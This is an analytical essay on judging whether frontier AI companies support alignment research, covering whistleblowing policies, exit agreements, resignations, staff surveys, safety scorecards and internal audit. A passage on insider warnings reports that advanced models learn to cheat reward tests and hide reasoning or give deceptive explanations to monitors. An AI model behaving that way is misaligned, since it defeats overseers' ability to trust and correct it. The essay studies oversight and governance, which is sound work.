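An alignment researcher who reports a serious problem and sees the launch go ahead anyway can accept the decision, take the finding to someone else, or resign. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have made it easier, at least formally, to take a finding to someone else. Resignations get far more attention, but most are weak evidence that a company undermines alignment research.

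### Where a researcher can take a finding

Take the model that lies to its testers, and suppose the researcher's manager wants to launch it regardless. The researcher could go to:

- another manager, who can probably follow the technical argument but may face the same launch date;
- an anonymous reporting line, which hides the researcher's name, though colleagues may guess it if only four people knew about the finding;
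- the board, which can overrule the chief executive but may not meet before the launch;
- a regulator or other public authority, which has legal powers but may have nobody able to judge the evidence quickly;
- the public, through a journalist or a social media post, which puts the most pressure on the company and usually gives the researcher the least legal protection.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting line run by the Compliance team, which can exchange messages with people without learning who they are. If someone reports misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews those involved, and the person who reported it normally gets an update within 30 days.

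OpenAI handles "AI Safety Concerns", such as unsafe model behaviour or gaps in alignment work, differently. Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation.

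The lying model would count as a safety concern unless somebody had deliberately broken a rule. If a middle manager had kept the finding from OpenAI's leaders, Compliance could help by getting it to them. But if the chief executive had read the finding and chosen to launch, Compliance could close the case. This is partly reasonable, because a company can't reopen every decision an employee dislikes, but it leaves the researcher without a clear way to appeal to the directors. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the published policy doesn't list either as a contact.

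Staff can also go to an outside authority, such as Congress or California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. But the policy lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct. According to its appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect someone who goes public in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

### What a sound policy contains

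The Future of Life Institute scores companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, most of them drawn from international standards. Four matter most to an alignment researcher:

- who the policy covers: former employees, contractors and outside research partners as well as current staff;
- protection from retaliation: a ban that extends to subtle punishments, such as leaving someone out of meetings, with checks after the case closes;
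- independent investigation: someone with technical knowledge who doesn't answer to the people involved, with deadlines and a right of appeal;
- freedom to speak: no non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company) that could stop people from disclosing safety problems.

By June 2026, only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. The table lists the institute's scores out of 10 for the five largest American developers in its index.

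| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The averages of the first three companies are too close to rank them. Google's score rests on its own description of a policy that outsiders can't read, while anyone can check the documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way messaging, which OpenAI's policy provides. Full marks on that point would raise its average to about 5.6. The institute also scored missing information as zero, so a company that received a zero may have a good procedure that it hasn't described.

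Even so, the low scores for investigation point to real gaps. The institute found no deadline in Anthropic's policy for acknowledging a report or telling the person who made it the outcome, and no right of appeal. It also found no separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The lack of one matters because staff report breaches of the safety framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that co-founders have held.

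Anthropic's published policy is also narrow. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies, points out that it covers only breaches of the safety framework. Anthropic hasn't published its policies on other misconduct. A channel for reporting breaches becomes less useful when the company weakens the rules. A researcher could have reported a failure to pause training when the 2023 framework required it, but since the February 2026 rewrite, the same decision might not break any rule.

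OpenAI's policy has improved a good deal. It grew from three pages in 2024 to 13 in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that it now at least partly addresses eight of the group's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI says it began the revision before receiving them. AIWI still can't tell how independent the Compliance team is from executives, or whether an employee could enforce the no-retaliation promise in court beyond what the law already guarantees. The policy also gives little explicit protection to someone who reports that the company misled a regulator or an outside evaluator about its models. The institute gave the policy 2 out of 10 on this point, which bears directly on whether a company reports its alignment results honestly.

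AIWI advises staff to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious, and cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people try internal channels first. To compare the risks, we would need to know what share of each group suffered retaliation.

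### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign restrictive agreements, and had a policy that threatened to take back stock options from those who did not cooperate. Altman retreated from that policy after it became public, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In June of that year, a group of current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half of the signatories stayed anonymous.

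Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the complaint in August because he worried the agreements might stop staff from going to regulators. The complaint is an allegation, but OpenAI's change of policy is good evidence that at least some of the old terms were hard to defend.

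The terms are now much better. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where it and an individual have agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict some public statements, but not reports to regulators or within the company. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

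### Do the records match the policies?

The institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had records inconsistent with their own policies. Most of the cases they relied on don't involve alignment research, so they show how each company treats dissent in general.

The main recent OpenAI case in the index is the January 2026 dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI cited an allegation of discrimination as its reason. The order of events can't settle whether that was the real reason. OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in autumn 2026 is more relevant, because Balesni had been discussing safety commitments with directors. An assessor would need to see the company's reasons and any reply from the three before treating it as retaliation.

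An AI engineer at Google DeepMind has claimed before a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it dismissed him for his opinions. In another British case, a Google sales employee alleged retaliation for reporting a manager, but the judge rejected all of her claims, so not every allegation should be counted as an offence. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls on companies to publish their policies, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three.

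The evidence against Meta is firmer because it rests partly on a legal ruling that Meta sought. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a memoir critical of the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting it or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. The memoir isn't about alignment research, but an alignment researcher who had signed similar terms would hesitate to criticise Meta in public. Meta says it is developing a procedure that would let staff report serious AI risks, anonymously if they wish, and would send every report to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk.

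The institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic in the year before June 2026. That is mildly encouraging, but the institute would also have found none if staff had been afraid to complain.

Figures would be more useful than isolated cases, but AI companies don't publish how many reports they receive or what happens to the people who make them. Of 70 Dutch companies in a study that AIWI cites, 54% publish statistics on whistleblowing. A high number of reports can be a good sign. In a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, those with more reports had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. A more direct measure of retaliation is how many people leave within a year of making a report, compared with colleagues in similar jobs.

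### The people who left OpenAI

OpenAI lost at least four safety leaders in a little over two years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and Leike publicly criticised the company's priorities. Miles Brundage, its adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left later that year. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, announced his departure during the July 2026 reorganisation.

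Less senior staff left as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, said that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included the co-founder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers. Kokotajlo thought they were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

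Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for these departures. If 15% of staff leave in a normal year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be less than one in a million. Even with 30% annual turnover, the chance would be only about one in 600. These figures assume that people leave independently, but colleagues often follow one another out, especially after their team loses its leaders. A single shock, such as the board crisis of November 2023, could therefore account for many of the exits.

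The count comes from one critic of the company, and some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work. But OpenAI did not give a different number when it defended its safety record in a published reply to Goldman.

Kokotajlo's account of the company is more useful than the number of departures. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments were gaining influence over what staff could publish. An auditor could check both claims against the company's records of which papers it approved and who made each decision.

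### Departures from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic has had fewer public resignations of this kind. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), one Anthropic researcher left in February 2026, partly to write poetry about the state of the world, and an OpenAI researcher left the same week, citing ethical concerns.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

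Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His resignation is therefore a protest against the race itself, and only weak evidence that Anthropic undermines its alignment researchers.

The reaction inside Anthropic may be more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems. Staff at a company that punished bad news would probably not post such things under their own names. An assessor could check in September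 2027 whether both still lead their teams.

There is much less evidence to compare from Google DeepMind and xAI. Axios mentions that researchers from Google have resigned over safety after years of work there, but doesn't name or count them. An Axios (2026) newsletter noted a run of departures from xAI in February 2026, but that alone does not show how many of those who left worked on safety or why they went. Journalists have also followed OpenAI more closely than its rivals since the board dismissed Altman, so a resignation there may be more likely to make the news.

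None of these companies appears to publish the normal turnover rate for its alignment researchers. Without that rate and the size of each team, a list of people who left can't show which company loses researchers fastest.

### How much should a resignation change an assessor's mind?

A resignation is useful evidence to the extent that it is more likely at a company that undermines alignment research than at one that doesn't. Bayes' rule turns this into a number:

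new probability = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the assessor's earlier estimate of the probability that the company undermines the research. The chance of seeing the evidence in a given year is a if the company undermines the research and b if it doesn't. The table uses p = 50% and invented percentages for a and b.

| What happens in a year | Chance if the company undermines the research | Chance if it doesn't | New probability |
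|---|---|---|---|
| Someone resigns in public protest | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Someone leaves silently | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| Nobody resigns in protest | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| Someone resigns in protest, at a company ten times as large | 97% | 65% | 60% |
| Someone resigns in protest, despite exit terms that silence most critics | 12% | 10% | 55% |

A public protest changes the assessor's estimate substantially, but a silent departure hardly does, because people often leave good employers to start companies, follow a partner to another city or earn more money.

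The fourth row represents the larger company as ten small ones. A company that size is likely to have at least one protest even if it treats its researchers well, so assessors should compare resignation rates instead of counting headlines.

The last row shows why exit agreements matter. Suppose the company that undermines the research makes departing staff sign agreements that keep most of them quiet, while the better company doesn't. A protest is then almost as likely at one company as at the other, so outsiders can learn little from either a protest or its absence. OpenAI's old terms were unfair to the people who signed them, and could also have hidden problems from outsiders.

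As with delayed launches, a second resignation adds much evidence only if it has a separate cause. If the first protest makes another likely at either kind of company, say 60% at one that undermines the research and 50% at one that doesn't, the second raises the probability that the company undermines the research only from 75% to 78%. Many of the resignations at OpenAI in 2024 followed the same board crisis, so an assessor shouldn't count each one as independent evidence.

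The assessor should also adjust the percentages for who the person was and what they said. The threefold ratio in the first row doesn't apply to Coxon's protest, because Coxon didn't claim in it that Anthropic mistreats its alignment research. Leike's protest justifies that ratio, and possibly a higher one, because he led the research and described a shortage of computing power that others confirmed.

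### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who leave unhappy have more reason to explain why in public. Someone who leaves an alignment team on good terms rarely writes a long post about how well the company supported the work, so the public record probably makes companies look worse than they are.

Money and confidentiality agreements can keep former employees from raising concerns. Someone with millions of dollars in shares loses money if a warning lowers the share price, and someone under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to describe the most important evidence. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before he would have received any of it, which makes his protest more credible. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too, so those shares seem an unlikely motive.

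Rivals also recruit alignment researchers, and someone who leaves silently may have left only for much higher pay. If the researcher does the same work at the new company, the old employer has lost a researcher, but alignment research as a whole may not have suffered. A researcher who joins a competitor and then criticises the old employer has a commercial interest in being believed. The criticism may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for supporting documents or colleagues who say the same.

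A company that recruits people because they fear catastrophic AI will probably see more protest resignations than one whose staff think the danger is exaggerated. So if a company has hardly any alignment researchers, the absence of protest isn't evidence in its favor.

### What current staff say

Current employees have begun to speak out in larger numbers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter shows widespread worry about the industry's speed, but it doesn't show whether the signatories' employers ignore their findings.

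On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries in the report. Models that earn rewards for passing tests can learn to cheat, and the most advanced ones increasingly hide their reasoning or give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

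Some employees also told Axios that they fear executives will put profit ahead of safety. This part of the report is the most relevant to the companies' structure, but also the vaguest. It describes what employees expect executives to do, and the published summaries give no example of executives overruling a finding.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. The delay is better evidence than either statement because it set back Anthropic's own work, though it addressed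 the model's security and not necessarily its alignment.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and their agreement makes it unlikely that one disgruntled person invented the concerns. But the two companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, so even if every source were an employee, Axios would have heard from only about one in 400 employees. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether they include most of the senior alignment researchers or hardly any.

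The leak is also ambiguous evidence about internal channels. Staff may have gone to Axios because nobody inside would listen, or the companies may discuss these dangers so openly that dozens of people knew enough to describe them.

### What an anonymous staff survey would add

A survey would reach the people who neither resign nor talk to journalists, and it would show how common a complaint is. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. No company in its index cites such a result. AIWI has surveyed AI company staff anonymously and quotes one who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, but it gives no percentages, so we can't tell how typical that view is.

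Agreement with a general statement about fear isn't enough to show whether alignment research has any influence. A survey could also ask alignment researchers:

- In the past year, did you decide not to report a problem because you expected trouble?
- When you last reported a serious problem, did someone with the authority to act on it reply within a month?
- Did your report change anything, and if not, did anyone explain why?
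- Has the company described your results to outsiders in a way you consider misleading?

The survey's response rate matters as much as the answers. If a company has 60 alignment researchers and 33 of the 45 who respond feel safe raising concerns, the result is 73%, which passes the institute's test. But the figure for all 60 could be from 55% to 80%, depending on how the other 15 feel, and those afraid to raise concerns may be the least likely to respond.

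An outside body should therefore run the survey, keep individual answers from the company, and publish the results without needing its approval. For the most sensitive questions, it could borrow a method from surveys of drug use. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether the coin prompted a particular "yes". If 60% answer "yes", the coin accounts for about 50 points, and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real figure is about 20%. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, but with 60 it is about 25, so the method suits a whole company better than a single team.

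The outside body should still report the alignment researchers' answers to the ordinary questions separately. If 80% of a company's 5,000 employees feel safe raising concerns but only half of its 60 alignment researchers do, readers can't see that difference in the company-wide figure.

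## How do the public scorecards grade companies, and what do they miss?

Public scorecards turn scattered evidence about AI companies into comparable grades. They are good at showing which companies disclose almost nothing about safety. They reveal much less about whether a company supports its alignment researchers, because most of their questions cover other topics and the companies supply most of the answers.

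### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it chose nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April, including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

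The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They worked from written grading standards, but the indicators had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could treat a company's legal structure as decisive and another could almost ignore it. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

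| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The numerical scores are more useful than the overall letter grades, which exaggerate small changes. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, just above the 2.3 cutoff for a C+. OpenAI's new score is 2.28, which is a C in the index's table but still a C+ in the accompanying text.

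### How much of the index concerns alignment research?

By a generous count, nine of the 37 indicators bear on support for alignment research. Four make up the existential safety domain: the company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its published safety research, and its help for outside researchers. The other five concern who can act on a finding or report a problem. One covers company structure and mandate, one covers the governance part of the safety framework, and three cover whistleblowing.

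Most of the remaining 28 cover subjects such as watermarks, privacy, bug bounties, military contracts and tests for dangerous capabilities. A few benchmarks measure how a model behaves, including whether it stays honest under pressure, but they don't show whether the company's alignment researchers contributed to the result.

None of the 37 indicators measures what share of computing power goes to alignment research, whom the researchers report to, or how many of them leave. The survey included a question about the size of each safety team, but no indicator depends on the answer. The indicator closest to reporting lines, "Company structure and mandate", covers whether a company's legal and governance arrangements contain enforceable commitments to put safety above profit. A company could move its alignment team from the research division to public relations without changing those arrangements.

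Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so Google DeepMind's C- is mostly a grade for whistleblowing rather than for who its researchers answer to. If a reviewer weighted all four equally, company structure would count for a quarter of that domain and about 4% of the overall score.

The index also missed OpenAI's July merger of its safety and research teams, Google's transfer of its responsibility team, and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which all came after its cut-off date. Those events are better evidence of how each company treats its researchers than much of what the reviewers graded.

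At least one reviewer also has doubts about alignment research as a company's main safety strategy. That reviewer said that alignment arguably works too well in some of the worst harms so far, including cyberattacks and suicides linked to chatbots, because the model obeys a criminal or flatters a distressed user. The cyberattacks do show that an obedient model can be dangerous. But developers hardly intend their models to flatter suicidal users, so the suicides look more like a reason to do better alignment research. A reviewer with this view might give little credit to a company with a large, well-supported alignment team.

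### What a different weighting changes

Counting all six domains equally is a choice, and other choices are just as defensible. Suppose that one domain counted for half of the total and the other five for a tenth each. The new score would be:

new score = 0.6 × published score + 0.4 × score in the chosen domain

The institute's tables give only letter grades for the domains, and it appears to round down. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports OpenAI's risk assessment score as 2.54, which the institute lists as a C+. The table below therefore uses the bottom of each letter's range. The exact scores could be up to 0.16 higher, or up to 0.28 higher for an F.

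| Company | Published score | Existential safety counts for half | Governance counts for half | Current harms counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.12 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.89 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.79 | 1.31 | 1.07 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.21 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

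If current harms counted for half the overall score, Meta would drop from fourth place to sixth, behind both Chinese companies. The top three would keep their order whichever domain counted for half, but the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would change. The lead is 0.38 in the published scores, for which the institute weighted the domains equally. It would be roughly 0.2 if existential safety counted for half and 0.6 if governance did.

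### Scoring the safety frameworks

A second method replaces the panel's discretion with a checklist. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria with fixed weights. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates companies' risk management. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

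For each criterion, a researcher looked for relevant passages in the framework and gave a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two other researchers checked the scores for consistency. The study prints the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can see where their judgment differs.

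| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 32% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 58% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 37% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% |

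Risk governance makes up a quarter of the study's overall score. It covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audits, oversight by the board or another body, culture and transparency. Culture is a tenth of the risk governance score, and its grade is based on what the framework says about leaders' commitment to safety, staff awareness of risk, and freedom to speak up.

xAI's 58% for culture shows the weakness of grading documents. It is the second-highest score of the twelve. xAI earned it partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and that it would protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results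 that it had promised.

The method can also underrate a company. OpenAI scored only 25% for freedom to speak up because its framework contains no promise to protect staff from retaliation, although a separate OpenAI policy does. The study leaves out such documents because large companies publish more of them and would otherwise have an advantage.

Companies promise very little on the criteria closest to alignment research, which cover ways to show that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm through misalignment. The study calls these assurance processes. The median score for them was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. A low score doesn't prove neglect, because methods for doing this may not exist yet. Risk governance has established methods, such as the risk committees and internal audits that other industries have used for decades. The median governance score was 20%, but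 a company that copied the best governance provisions from its competitors' frameworks would score 75%.

That gap could be encouraging, since it shows companies can commit to far more than most do. But a company could copy the provisions word for word and change nothing else. The study measures whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. For example, OpenAI gets 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, even though leaders can override it.

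Companies also revise their frameworks faster than researchers reassess them. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. But the study's detailed scoring makes such changes easier to spot. Google DeepMind's score for advisory bodies fell after a revision replaced the names of three councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

### AI Lab Watch

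AI Lab Watch was largely the work of one person. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks, grouped them into categories, and used public information to score seven companies. Each criterion's weight depended on its importance for safety and how much it revealed about a company.

This scorecard separated doing safety research from being ready to act on the risks it identifies more clearly than the other two do. Anthropic scored 70%, DeepMind 52% and OpenAI 35% for research and support for outside researchers. They scored 4%, 8% and 3% respectively for preparing to catch models that scheme against their developers, or to use such models safely. A company could therefore score highly for published research with almost no visible preparation for one of the main problems that research covers.

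Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so these scores reflect how things looked then. The site describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". Readers of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) asked why the site displayed so many numbers when its creator had doubts about them, and what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing or any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the categories where companies differed most.

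Percentages from different scorecards aren't directly comparable. An earlier scorecard by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence found that no company met more than 82% of best practices, while the best score in SaferAI's framework study was 34%. The difference doesn't show that companies got worse, because the two used different standards. The Centre used 42 policies from a government list, whereas SaferAI's researchers chose standards that they knew were beyond current practice.

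Rankings can also depend on the method. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the framework study because its framework described threats and monitoring in more detail. On AI Lab Watch, Meta scored 5% and DeepMind 20%.

### How far to trust the grades

All three scorecards depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish companies that do little from those that disclose little. A company that gives 1% of its computing power to alignment research and publishes a detailed framework, a whistleblowing policy and twenty papers would get a better grade than one that gives 10% and publishes almost nothing.

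Reviewers for the previous edition of the scorecard saw a persistent difference between companies' published frameworks and what the companies actually did, the Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025. The panel can mark a company down for such a difference only if people outside the company know about it, for example because journalists or courts have exposed it.

Small differences in the index are unreliable because reviewers are free to weigh evidence differently. If one of four reviewers in a domain gave a company a C instead of a B, its domain score would fall by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04. OpenAI lost its C+ after a smaller fall than that, and the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is only a quarter as large. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how often reviewers disagreed by a full letter grade. They did disagree about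 what a lack of evidence means. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation.

The institute behind the scorecard also campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company could give half its computing power to alignment research and still do badly on that indicator. Another indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in the information sharing domain equally, each of these two would count for less than 2% of the overall score, so neither explains the large gaps between companies.

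Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. The objection is partly fair for indicators such as whether a company protects a model's safeguards from later modification. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, and few customers could do the alignment research themselves.

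SaferAI had a different conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third overall in the study and second for risk governance. The study discloses this and publishes its reasoning, so anyone can check whether SaferAI's researchers scored G42 generously.

The scorecards also share evidence. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and material for its framework grades, though its own reviewers do the scoring. It takes part of its record of published safety research from AI Lab Watch. When two scorecards give a company similar grades, both grades may be based on the same document.

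The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. This is a serious gap for alignment research, because a framework can't show whether a manager listens to a researcher with bad news. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify that a company's models are safe to use.

### Do scorecards make companies disclose more?

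The main defence of scorecards is that companies dislike low grades and will publish more to avoid them. Stelling and colleagues argue that comparing companies also makes it harder for one to dismiss a commitment as impractical, because the comparison shows that a competitor has already made it. They cite four studies to support their claim that companies often respond to public evaluation, but none is about AI companies. The studies are general research on reputation, recruitment and the shaming of corporate offenders, except for one on contraceptive use among Nigerian teenagers, which was evidently cited by mistake.

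Companies have disclosed more in some areas since the index began. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and by June 2026 Anthropic had done so too. But OpenAI published its policy only after journalists revealed the restrictive terms in it, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative was also campaigning for publication. The index was at most part of the reason for Anthropic's decision. New safety frameworks are just as hard to attribute to the index, because companies had legal deadlines to meet in America and Europe.

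Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies at first had little interest in taking part. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, but employees could confirm or deny it. Participation has grown since then, but in 2026 xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

The survey answers themselves are better evidence, because they include information that is not public. For instance, Google DeepMind described parts of its unpublished whistleblowing policy. Disclosing more can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it indicated that the testing ended only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then told OpenAI to assess the risks before such use. Reviewers had less to criticise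 at companies that disclosed nothing on the subject.

There is little sign so far that low grades improve what companies do. Of the eight companies in both the December and July editions, only Meta raised its score, from 1.10 to 1.32. The comparison is rough because the institute added two indicators on current harms and a new reviewer joined the panel.

A scorecard probably has more influence when it includes specific requests. The Future of Life Institute lists recommendations for each company, such as Google DeepMind establishing clear decision-making authority, and anyone can check later whether the company followed them. The institute could do the same for alignment research by making the share of computing power a company devotes to it a separate indicator, with no credit for a blank answer. If several companies that now keep this figure secret disclosed it within a year, that would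 be much better evidence that scorecards work.

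## Who can check from the inside, and what must companies disclose?

An auditor with access to a company's records can see things that no scorecard shows, such as the memo a chief executive read before approving a launch. Internal auditors work for the company and report to its board, while external auditors come from an independent body. Neither kind appears to have published a check of whether alignment findings are considered in release decisions at a frontier AI company. Laws in Europe and California now require some disclosure, but most information that would reveal a company's structure goes to regulators or directors, not the public.

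### How internal audit would work

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) describes how large companies usually divide risk management among three groups. The teams that build and run a product manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance staff advise those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report their findings to the board. Schuett expects an internal audit team at an AI developer to find controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

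The unit needs a written mandate that protects it from the people it checks. The board, not the chief executive, should appoint its head, set the head's pay and approve any dismissal. Gomez and colleagues describe how the head then proposes an audit plan, based on where the company's risks are greatest, for the board to approve. The plan should name alignment research, because auditors with a background in finance and security may otherwise check only the areas they know.

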